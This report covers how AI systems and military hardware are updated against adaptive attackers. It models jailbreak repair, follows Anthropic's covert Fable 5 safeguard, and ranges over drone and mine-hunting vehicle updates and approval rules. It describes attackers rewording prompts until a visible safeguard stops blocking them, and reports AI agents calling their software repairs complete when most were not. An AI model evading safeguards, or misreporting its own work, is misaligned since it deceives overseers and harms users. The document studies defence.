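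Repairs don't always work. If half of them fail but do no other damage, the chance of discovery and successful repair drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of rounds rises from 1,221 to 2,442. It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Because a model's answers vary, Majumdar and Chavan count an attack as repaired if its success rate is below a chosen limit, so a persistent attacker may still get through.

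The least realistic assumption is that later updates never undo a repair. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can disrupt a model's safety training, and Sangfor allows an update to its guardrail to score up to five points lower on an earlier threat. Even a low rate of undone repairs can leave many attacks open. Suppose each round finds and repairs 1% of the open attacks but reopens 0.1% of the repaired ones. The number of open attacks then stops falling at around 9% of the total, or about 900 out of 10,000.

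Majumdar and Chavan recommend what amounts to regression testing, in which the developer tests each update against a growing set of attacks the system should block and harmless requests it should allow. This protects only the cases in the set unless the developer can show that a fix also covers similar ones.

Repairs that cover related attacks save a lot of time. Suppose each round picks one of 10,000 attacks at random, and each repair fixes only that attack. Fixing them all takes about 97,900 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 519 rounds. This supports training classifiers on many generated variations of a captured jailbreak. However, the experiments on rapid response show that real repairs reduce a family's success rate without eliminating it.

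### Why a growing set is never finished

The list of possible attacks also changes. A model that can read longer documents is open to attacks that were too long for the old limit, and a new tool gives attackers new actions to try to trigger. Majumdar and Chavan extend their proof to this case, but the conclusion is weaker. Each attack will eventually stop working, though there may never be a time when all of them have stopped.

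Suppose there are infinitely many possible attacks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the developer fixes them in order, one per round. Each attack eventually stops working permanently, as attack 500 does in round 500. But after round 500, attack 501 and every higher-numbered attack still work.

If a system keeps gaining abilities, the number of open attacks may level off instead of reaching zero. If ten new attacks become possible in each round and the team has a 1% chance per round of finding each one, the number will level off at about 1,000. The developer can reduce that number by finding attacks faster or by adding abilities more slowly.

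Majumdar and Chavan use the same distinction to answer a 2026 argument by Apostol Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every attack. With updates, the set is no longer fixed, because the developer can replace each imperfect set with another that covers more. But the set in use on any particular day is still imperfect, and someone facing an attack that day would need a perfect one.

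### When faster repair makes attacks rarer

Even if some attacks will always work, a developer can try to make them not worth looking for. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a second game. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and on repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this decision and chooses how hard to search. The two sides then race to find a weakness. If the attacker finds one first, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it.

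The defender's rate of discovery is *m* and its rate of repair is *μ*. The attacker's incentive, *θ*, rises with the value of a compromise and the productivity of the search, and falls with the cost of searching. When the attacker chooses the most profitable level of search, the probability of compromise is 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*). If *mμ* is at least *θ*, the attacker does best by not searching.

Faster repair makes compromises rarer as well as shorter, provided the defender keeps discovering weaknesses at the same rate. A break-in that lasts a day is worth less to attackers than one that lasts a month, so they put less effort into it. But if repair becomes cheaper, a defender trying to minimise total cost may spend less on discovery. Over a range of prices, this reduction exactly offsets the deterrent effect of faster repair, so compromises become shorter but not rarer.

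Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples show both outcomes. Rates and times are in the model's own units:

| Attacker's cost of searching | Defender's choice | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No extra spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | Faster repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | More discovery only | 2.78 | 1 | 58% | 0.58 |
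| 0.25 | Some of both | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 |

The discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate is the same in the last two rows, so the chance of compromise is too. The defender who pays for both has less than half the compromised time, but this gain would not show if a company reported only its number of break-ins.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to real attacks. The game also assumes that attackers can see how much the defender spends and weigh costs sensibly, which describes a criminal business better than someone who breaks models for fun. The defender in the game also bears the harm from attacks, but when an AI system is misused, much of the harm may fall on other people. A developer that considers only its own losses would therefore spend less on protection than the public might want.

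### Counting the days of exposure

Repair time matters even if faster repairs don't discourage attackers. Suppose attackers take 30 days on average to break a system after each repair. If the next repair takes 18 days, the system is exposed for 18 days of every 48, or 37.5% of the time. If it takes one day, the system is exposed for one day in 31, or about 3% of the time.

| Average repair time | Share of time exposed | Days exposed per year | Breaks per year |
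|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 37.5% | 137 | 7.6 |
| 10 days | 25% | 91 | 9.1 |
| 1 day | 3.2% | 12 | 11.8 |

The faster developer suffers more breaks because its system is intact for more of the year, so there is more time in which a new break can happen. A developer that takes 18 days to make each repair would need it to hold for 540 days instead of 30 to get the same 3% exposure. Speeding up the repair may well be easier than making it hold 18 times as long.

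A rushed repair can reduce exposure even if it doesn't last 30 days. If a repair takes one day and lasts five, the system is exposed for about 17% of the time, less than half of 37.5%. But users would have to put up with an update every six days, and each one could cause a regression.

The repair time in this calculation starts when the attack first works and ends when the fix has reached every account. If engineers take 17 days to notice an attack and one day to fix it, the system is exposed for 18 days. Better monitoring would then help far more than faster training.

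Days of exposure are a good measure of harms that build up gradually, such as spam or fraud, but a poor one if a single successful request could lead to a disaster. This is because the developer that makes repairs in one day gives attackers about 12 chances a year to make such a request, while the slower developer gives them about eight.

### An experiment in which attackers won 115 of 117 rounds

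In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set AI agents against each other to test whether repairs survive an attacker who can study them. They tested repairs to ordinary software, not to the safeguards of AI systems. The five programs they used had flaws with no published fixes, including some real vulnerabilities that they had reported privately but nobody had yet patched. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

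In each round the researchers analysed, the defender changed the program's code and the attacker then responded. The attacker could read the changes, and the defender could see the attacker's earlier exploits. Each round started with the software as the previous round had left it. To win, the defender needed a repair that built correctly, kept the program working and withstood attack. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds, and the defender's two wins were in the same program.

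The score probably overstates what the attackers achieved. They also won if the defender's repair broke the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 involved a successful attack. In separate tests, a group of AI systems averaged a repair score of zero on two of the five programs. Some defenders in the main experiment may therefore have lost because they couldn't repair the flaw, whether or not their opponent adapted.

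Heldt and colleagues also caution that the rounds weren't independent. The same agents continued from one round to the next, so a defender that misunderstood a flaw could lose many rounds for the same reason. The result describes these contests and doesn't show that 98% of repairs will fail.

Heldt and colleagues describe one clear case of adaptation. The defender changed the code, and a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. The attacker read the repair, and a later test showed a successful attack. Across all the defenders' work, the researchers found 524 points at which the original exploit had stopped working and they had results for at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded at 92 of these points, or about 18%. Some of these were unfinished repairs, but the figure is a good argument against re-testing with only the attack that prompted the fix.

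Agents also overestimated their own repairs. Among the repairs to the non-public programs that agents described as complete, 12 had known scores, and nine of those received less than full marks. A developer that lets AI agents repair its safeguards would need to test each repair separately before counting it as fixed.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to AI safeguards. An attacker who can read a software patch has an advantage over someone probing a hosted classifier, who sees only which requests get through. But engineers can sometimes remove a software flaw completely by correcting the faulty code, while a retrained classifier usually still makes some mistakes.

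### Visible and hidden safeguards

Developers can make probing harder by hiding a safeguard's decisions. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The cybersecurity and biology safeguards worked openly, but when users asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Anthropic deliberately limited how useful Fable 5's answers were without telling the users. Willison (2026) reproduced the original description, which Anthropic has since replaced.

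Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page document about the model, so it hid each intervention but not the safeguard's existence. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The work it meant to restrict included building the systems that train large models and designing the chips for them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

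Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for advanced AI research but let everyone else do so (Fortune, 2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, however frustrating they were, and criticized only the hidden one.

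Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard within days. Flagged requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and software that uses the model directly receives a reason for any refusal. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company said it had originally hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making that robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

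When a safeguard shows that it has blocked a request, an attacker can keep changing the wording until the notice disappears, so the developer needs a wider safety margin to make that harder. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, but gave no figure for the increase. At 10 million requests a day, a safeguard that affects 0.03% of them affects 3,000. If a visible safeguard had to flag three times as many to be as effective as a hidden one, it would affect another 6,000.

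But a hidden false positive harms the user more than a visible one. A researcher who sees a notice can use another model or complain, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend weeks on bad code or publish a wrong result. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared for academic research, partly because of the secrecy. Outside testers would also have had trouble telling a weak model from a deliberately weakened one. Since users can't report an error they can't see, the developer loses one of its best ways of finding false positives.

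Hiding the intervention might not have worked for long either. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks out, and outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions. A well-funded rival could have looked for the intervention by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's, but honest users had no reason to check, so they were the most likely to be fooled.

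Some of the drawbacks of a visible safeguard may also be temporary. Anthropic says in the system card that it prioritised robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. It released its biology update two months later.

Monitoring can stay hidden with much less downside, because it doesn't alter the answer. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system Anthropic has run since June 2026. After answering, Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation may involve harmful activity. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. On Fable 5, the system picked up 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

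Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 1% for this system. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 100,000 out of 10 million harmless conversations a day. That would be far too many to block, but other software could sort through them before a person looked at any. Flagging a conversation without blocking it also gives an attacker no immediate sign of having been noticed. Developers could reasonably tell users whenever a safeguard changes what they receive, but keep secret what the monitoring looks for and the scores and thresholds behind each decision.

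### Identity checks and tiered access

A developer can also change who the users are, as Anthropic did when it reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners. At the same time, it was setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to abilities that Fable 5 withholds. In both cases, the developer relies on what it knows about the person as well as the wording of the request.

The share of a classifier's blocks that are mistaken depends on who is using the system. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 from the public is malicious, then out of a million requests it will stop 950 malicious ones and block 9,990 harmless ones. If vetting users reduces the malicious share to one in 100,000, the same classifier will stop nine or ten malicious requests per million and still block about 10,000 harmless ones. The classifier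 may be worth using for the public but not for the vetted group.

Identity is also harder to change than wording. In Hardt and colleagues' framework, an attacker can rephrase a prompt with almost no effort, while establishing a convincing job history at a hospital or security company takes a great deal. Identity checks make bans more effective because a person who has used up their only verified identity can't easily start again, whereas someone who can open a new account in a minute loses little from a ban.

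Vetting doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because attackers can target the vetted users. Suppose 111 organisations, the number reportedly approved for Mythos in June, each gave access to 50 people. If each account had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, there would be a 99.6% chance of at least one theft. The thief could then use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, which identity checks on users would not prevent.

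These checks also burden honest people. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and someone living under a hostile government may have good reason not to hand over a passport. Moussouris objects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, and the same objection applies to any scheme that approves a short list of institutions. The checks achieve little if an open-weight model offers the same help.

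Tiered access suits dangerous abilities that relatively few people need and whose users a developer can realistically check. Work on dangerous viruses is a good candidate, because many of the researchers belong to institutions that can confirm who they are. Tiered access would suit ordinary debugging poorly, since millions of people do it and most have no credentials to show. The developer would also need to repeat its checks, because a person's job, account security and intentions can change after approval.

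## Updating systems with hardware in the field

To get its underwater drones to recognise a new kind of mine, a navy has to install an updated model on machines that may be at sea, out of radio range and built in different years. This takes longer than updating a hosted model, and the drones' hardware limits what the update can contain.

### What the hardware limits

A hosted model can run on as many processors as its owner will pay for, but a model on a drone has to run on a small computer that shares a battery with the motors. Engineers therefore often shrink a model before they load it. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need, but the rounding changes some of the model's answers, so engineers have to test the shrunken version on the processor that will run it. Speed matters too. If a retrained model is more accurate but takes 0.3 seconds to process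 an image instead of 0.1, a drone flying at 60 km/h travels about 5 metres, rather than 1.7, before it can react to what its camera saw.

Sensors set a harder limit, because training can't recover information that the sensor never recorded. If a camera has 1,000 pixels across a view 500 metres wide, each pixel covers half a metre, so a drone 30 centimetres across is smaller than one pixel. Retraining won't make the drone reliably visible at that distance.

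Radio barely travels through seawater, so submerged vehicles usually communicate by sound. At 5,000 bits a second, a 50-megabyte model would take about 22 hours to arrive. The REMUS 130, an underwater vehicle from the American shipbuilder HII (2026), can run for up to 10 hours. Once the vehicle is back on deck, a good wireless connection could transfer the same file in seconds. For aircraft, the main obstacle may be jamming by an enemy, possibly the same one the update is meant to defeat.

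The owner also can't update every vehicle at once. If each of 50 vehicles has a 20% chance of getting a usable connection each day, about five will still lack the update after ten days. After three weeks, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one vehicle still lacks it.

A faulty update can also cause a collision that injures people before anyone has time to restore the old software. For example, nobody can safely restart a drone's flight controls in mid-air to reverse an update.

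### From field data to a working update

DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for ‘battle management’ of AI* describes how the US Air Force hoped in 2024 to update models during operations. In one example, bad weather makes a drone's vision model unreliable. An officer in a forward tent notices the drop in performance, and a safety officer decides whether the mission can continue with the existing model. If it can't, they work with remote engineers to find the cause, choose between replacing and retraining the model, and set a time to send the new one. The Air Force wanted software to show officers the trade-offs, since a better model may take longer to train and test. It had no working system yet and was asking companies for proposals. It also acknowledged that research on detecting drift was "still in its infancy".

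Data collection is awkward because the most useful recordings are of mines that the vehicle missed, and divers or another sensor must find those mines. Engineers therefore need the raw sonar recordings as well as the vehicle's list of detections, and they need to know which sensor and software version produced each one.

Most AI models don't learn by themselves in the field, as the National Academies committee pointed out, so engineers have to retrain them. They should mix recordings of the new mine with older examples, because the old mines are still dangerous. Somebody also has to decide when retraining is necessary. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that guidance on what should trigger retraining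 and how to trace a model's history was weak or missing. A well-run programme could fill these gaps in the written guidance itself.

Engineers can test the new model first in simulation, on thousands of artificial seabeds, and then on a range with dummy mines. A simulator may get the echoes wrong, and a range has only one kind of seabed. If the processor has room for both the old and new models, the new one can also run in shadow mode on real missions, which means its output is recorded but doesn't steer the vehicle. This gives better evidence than simulation or a range. Engineers have to count false alarms as well as misses. If a vehicle passes 10,000 harmless objects, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 3% means 200 more objects for divers or other vehicles to check.

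Once a version passes, the developer signs the package. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. The vehicle holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone alters the file on the way, the check fails and the vehicle rejects the file. However, a signature doesn't show that the software works, and an authentic file can still be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in July 2024.

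Old packages keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who saved one could load it to bring back a weakness that engineers have since fixed. To prevent this, the vehicle can refuse any package with a lower version number than the one it last ran. But that would also block a legitimate rollback, so engineers need another way to restore the old version, such as signing it again under a higher number.

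The vehicle should have enough storage for two versions of its model. It can then receive the new version during a mission but switch to it only when parked, docked or on deck. If the new version fails to start or fails a short self-test, the vehicle restarts with the old one. For faults that appear later, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the new model. For example, a driverless car might pull over, an underwater vehicle might surface, and an armed drone might abandon its attack.

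Finally, the vehicle reports the fingerprint of the software it is running. A delivery record isn't enough, because a technician may have loaded the package without restarting the machine. The Air Force plan calls for trackers that show where each platform is and which models it carries. Until a vehicle reports back, its owner should assume it still has the old version.

Signing doesn't protect a vehicle that the enemy captures. The captors may be able to copy its model and test disguises against it for as long as they like. Losing one vehicle can therefore change the threat model for every other vehicle that runs the same software.

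### Lionfish: from six months to six days

Lionfish is a small underwater vehicle that HII developed from its commercial REMUS 300 for the US Navy to hunt for mines, gather intelligence and support anti-submarine and electronic warfare. Taylor (2024) reports in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* that the Lionfish team found the vehicle needed critical software updates, including better searching and avoidance. The team had to take the software out of the vehicle and post it to engineers, who returned it six months later. Doug Beck, who led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in April 2024 that new tools had cut the turnaround to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with the Australians.

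The post can account for only a small part of a six-month delay. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives another reason. Domino supplies software to Project AMMO, the Navy's programme for updating mine-recognition models. Before the project started in 2022, the Navy tied these updates to hardware maintenance, so a new model had to wait until the vehicle came back. The project separated the two schedules. Domino says retraining now takes six days instead of 12 months, and getting a model onto a vehicle takes six days instead of six months.

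Both drift and enemy action make these updates necessary. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by the software vendor Latent AI, says the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. The adversary also keeps changing its tactics and equipment.

The need to update systems in the field became urgent in 2026, when the US Navy had to look for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that in April the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's software shows the Navy how well its detection models are performing and lets it send out corrections. The company's chief operating officer said the technology could prepare vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year, but he wasn't describing an update that had already happened.

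The claims of faster updates come mostly from officials who commissioned the work or companies that sell it. Verdict cites a similar drop, from six months to a few days, but that figure also comes from the Defense Innovation Unit. These people are well placed to know the times, and their accounts broadly agree. But Beck and Domino don't give detection rates, so it isn't clear whether a model updated in six days finds mines as well as one updated in six months, or whether it finds the new mine but misses more of the old ones.

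The Navy ordered 82 more Lionfish on September 24, 2026, and will use Lionfish to replace the ageing Mk 18 Mod 1 Swordfish, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Awards HII Mod For 82 More Lionfish SUUVs*. Naval Today's *US Navy orders 82 additional Lionfish SUUVs* (2026) puts the total ordered at 175, of which HII had delivered 50 by October 21. Updating a few vehicles in an exercise is much easier than updating 175 on different ships, and there is no public figure for how long updating the full fleet takes.

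### When software is not enough

Engineers can often find out whether a vehicle needs new hardware by replaying its recordings in a laboratory. If a large model with plenty of time can find the mine in the recording, the sensor is good enough. The engineers can then try to make a model small enough to run on the vehicle do the same, and if they can't, the vehicle needs a faster processor. If neither experts nor large models can tell the mine from a rock, the vehicle probably needs better sonar or a second kind of sensor.

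Radios have similar limits. Software can move a transmission to another channel, but only within the frequency range that the radio and antenna support. If an enemy can jam that whole range, the vehicle needs a different radio or a way to operate without one.

New hardware can also require software changes. A sharper camera produces different images from those the model trained on, so detection may get worse until engineers retrain the model. A faster processor may use more power and shorten the mission. Adding a sensor changes the vehicle's weight and balance, so engineers may have to test its handling as well as its detection.

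Owners can schedule a hardware refresh to replace parts that will become too slow or hard to buy. A refresh is cheaper if the original design has spare power, space and computing capacity and uses standard connectors. HII (2026) says the REMUS 300 has an open design that lets operators add new equipment quickly. The REMUS 130, which the company first delivered in June 2026, is the third generation of an older series and has new electronics. It uses the same control software as the REMUS 300 and the larger REMUS 620, so some improvements can carry over between vehicles. These are the maker's descriptions. Owners still have to test each new part with the rest of the vehicle.

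### Why mixed fleets take longer to test

Old vehicles usually stay in service after new ones arrive. HII says that more than 90% of the REMUS vehicles it delivered in the past 25 years are still in active service. If a fleet has three hardware types and four software versions, it can have 12 configurations. An invented example for a mine-hunting fleet shows how they might differ:

| Hardware | Software 1 | Software 2 | Software 3 | Software 4 |
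|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sonar, old processor | Runs | Runs | Runs | Too slow |
| Old sonar, new processor | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| New sonar, new processor | Can't read sonar | Can't read sonar | Runs | Runs |

Three of the 12 combinations don't work, and the vehicles should block them from loading. The other nine might all start normally but differ in how many mines they find, because the same model may run more slowly on the old processor or receive different images from the new sonar.

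For each configuration, 299 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate under 1%. Testing all 12 configurations would therefore take 3,588 trials, or about 180 days for a team that can run 20 a day. Excluding the three configurations that don't work reduces this to 135 days. If the owner could move every vehicle to one software version that runs on all three types, the team would need only 45 days.

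Vehicles that work together also need to be tested together. Twelve configurations can form 78 pairs, including pairs with matching configurations. Two vehicles might each work well alone but divide the search area differently, so that both skip the same strip of seabed.

Engineers can repeat some tests in a laboratory, by feeding recorded data to one computer and sensor of each type, and save the sea trials for behaviour that depends on the whole vehicle. Each software version the owner retires also removes up to three configurations to test. But a vehicle that can't run the latest version will then operate without new security fixes unless its owner replaces the hardware, maintains an older version or takes the vehicle out of service.

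### Jamming and drone changes in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has forced both sides to make this kind of decision repeatedly. Early in the war, pilots controlled small drones by radio, and Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes how jammers shrank during 2023 to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier could carry. Ukrainians had already added signal amplifiers and moved antennas away from the pilots.

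Drone makers also changed the radios. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023 small attack drones mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Over the next two years they spread to frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. If a jammer spreads the same power over ten times as much of the spectrum, each frequency gets only a tenth of the power, so the defenders need many more jammers. Molloy reports that jamming coverage along the front still has gaps.

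Many makers also switched from analogue video, which an enemy could watch on a portable receiver, to digital links that hop between frequencies. The pilot's equipment and the drone change channels in the same pattern, which an eavesdropper doesn't know. Engineers can change the pattern in software, but going from analogue to digital requires new equipment at both ends. One interviewee said that the software, circuit boards and frequencies had all changed over a year of use.

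Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. The drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable. Ukrainian companies had experimented with this in 2022, but a Ukrainian specialist first documented it on Russian drones in March 2024. Molloy says Ukrainians copied the Russian version within a week. Mass production took much longer, partly because of the price of the cable. One manufacturer told her that 500 metres originally cost $1,000. At that price, a 15-kilometre spool would cost $30,000. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia increased production from November 2024, while Ukraine struggled to expand its own.

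In January 2026, drones controlled through a cable typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, with reports of much longer flights. The cable protects them from jamming, but it can catch on trees, and its spool makes the drones heavier and slower. This made them easier to shoot down in some places. Because soldiers could not jam them, they used shotguns.

Other drones use onboard computer vision to keep following a target if jamming cuts the link near the end of a flight. These drones need a vision model and a processor that can run it fast enough, but no cable. Kostiuk and colleagues found that even simple navigation and aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles. They say that people still control decisions to kill, and that most AI at the front does narrow jobs such as tracking a target or correcting a route. The enemy can also try to defeat a tracking model with smoke, decoys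 or unfamiliar camouflage, and the next repair may then be retraining the model instead of installing a new radio.

A supplier can also change a system's capabilities without touching its hardware. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service. The Institute for the Study of War reported that this was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges, and that Russian forces were looking for alternatives. They were also using mesh networks, in which drones or ground stations pass signals to one another.

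Several researchers have estimated how fast these changes happen:

| What changes | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Major modifications to Ukrainian long-range drones | Four to six weeks | Molloy |
| Reconnaissance drones and the interceptors that hunt them | Changes every week, according to one interviewee | Molloy |
| New drones and defences on both sides | Two weeks to three months | Samuel Bendett of the think tank CNA, quoted by CEPA |
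| Russia's Geran attack drone | Weeks, not years | CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* |

These times measure different things. A unit may change an antenna in an afternoon, while a factory takes weeks to make the same change to every drone. Some interviewees are manufacturers, who have reason to emphasise their speed. Still, a six-month update would be too slow, because on Bendett's estimate the enemy could have changed equipment or defences two to 13 times before it arrived.

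Russia can update the Geran quickly partly because it accepts failures that other owners couldn't. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Russia tries improvised changes to the drone in combat, then standardises those that work and drops the rest. A failed experiment loses little more than a drone that was going to destroy itself anyway, unless it hits unintended people. The Navy can't experiment this way on a vehicle it expects to use for 25 years, and a carmaker certainly can't do so with passengers.

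### Reprogramming electronic-warfare systems

Air forces updated equipment to counter changing threats long before they used machine learning. A military aircraft carries a receiver that warns the crew when a radar is tracking them. It measures features of each signal, such as its frequency and the time between pulses, and compares them with a library of known radars. If it finds a match, it can display a warning or start jamming. When an enemy changes its radars, specialists update the library, usually without changing the program that reads it.

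US joint doctrine on electronic warfare divides reprogramming into four stages: determine the threat, determine the response, create the change and implement it. Intelligence staff collect the new signal and check whether existing equipment recognises it. Specialists then decide whether to change the tactics, the software or the hardware. Telling pilots to avoid an area may be enough for a few days, while engineers prepare and test a new entry for the threat library. If the receiver can't pick up the new frequency at all, engineers have to modify the hardware.

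Library entries have the same trade-off as classifier thresholds. Suppose a known radar sends pulses 500 to 520 microseconds apart, and a new version sends them 480 microseconds apart. Engineers could widen the entry to cover 470 to 520, but if a harmless civilian radar uses 475, pilots will get false warnings. A separate entry that also checks frequency may work better. Testers then play recorded or simulated signals to the real receiver to check that it recognises the new radar and still identifies the old ones.

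Armed forces also keep some radar settings, known as wartime reserve modes, secret until a war starts. Because the other side has not seen these signals, its test libraries cannot include them. Its reprogramming units therefore practise the whole process in peacetime, from collecting a signal to loading the update onto the aircraft.

Drone and vehicle makers can copy the way radar library updates are organised more easily than the technique itself. An engineer can often add one radar to a library and check which existing entries it overlaps. Adding one mine to a neural network means retraining it, which may change how it identifies other objects. But the makers can still decide before an attack who collects samples, who approves a change and which vehicles get it first.

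### A driverless-car recall

In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles whose driving software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had identified 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024, which injured no one and were caused by a safety fault rather than an attacker.

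Chains and gates don't adapt to Waymo's software, so a varied collection of them can remain a useful test for years. Waymo also had advantages that the Navy lacks. Its taxis return regularly to depots with good connections, and the affected vehicles all ran the same generation of its driving system.

Waymo repaired the fault with new software, which it had finished installing across its fleet by December 26, 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

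## When an update needs new approval

Waymo needed no federal approval to install its repair, because American law lets vehicle makers certify their own products. In the EU or Japan, a carmaker that changes approved driving software may have to go back to the authority that approved it. Regulators base their approval on tests of one configuration. If they had to approve every new configuration, a guardrail like Sangfor's, which can change overnight, would have updates awaiting approval most of the time. But the system in use may soon differ from the one they approved if they never review changes.

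### Three kinds of approval

A regulator can approve each significant change separately. It can also approve in advance a plan that lists the changes the maker may make and the tests each must pass. Or it can approve the maker's process for handling updates and leave most individual updates to the maker. American state laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) require no approval, but they do require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

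| Rule | What triggers a new review | Who decides | What the maker must re-test | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | A substantial change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures | Three senior Pentagon officials | Critical safety features after any change, and new operating states | Waiver from the deputy secretary |
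| US change control plans, medical devices | A significant change outside the approved plan | The medical-device regulator | Whatever the plan specifies | No special route, but pure security fixes usually need no application |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Temporary permission from a national authority |
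| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | None for approval, but a continuing duty to assess risks | The provider, under European Commission supervision | Dangerous abilities and resistance to attack | Not needed |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software | An update that affects an approved function | The maker first, then the approval authority | The affected functions and the safety of the update | None specified |
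| California and New York, frontier models | A new or substantially modified model, for disclosure only | The developer | Whatever its published rules specify | Not needed |

### Autonomous weapons

The strictest of these rules is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

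A modified version needs both approvals again if it differs so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Relevant differences include changes in "expected adversarial countermeasures", so a change in the threat model can help trigger a review. Suppose the officials approved a drone on the assumption that the enemy would hide vehicles under netting. The enemy then starts using heated decoys, and engineers retrain the drone to recognise them. Both the algorithm and the expected countermeasures have changed. The directive sets no numerical threshold, so the officials would have to judge whether the difference is substantial, and a Pentagon working group can advise them.

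This trigger applies only to modified versions, so if the engineers do nothing, the drone keeps its approval while the decoys fool it. The directive partly deals with this by requiring the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. But two rounds of senior review are much more trouble than extra tests, so programme managers in a hurry have reason to describe a retrained model as a minor change.

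The testing rules apply whether or not the senior officials get involved. Engineers have to check, with automated tools where feasible, that changes made after a weapon's first operational test haven't weakened critical safety features. They also have to look for new operating states, such as a mode in which the drone keeps searching after it loses a target. The Pentagon's independent test office can order further tests of such a state, and may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. Since the 2025 cuts, that office has had fewer people to decide which updates to examine more closely.

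The directive treats slow updating as a safety problem. Before a weapon enters service, tests have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate section on testing.

Many military systems fall outside the senior review. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed mine-hunter can receive a new model without the review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack don't need the review either.

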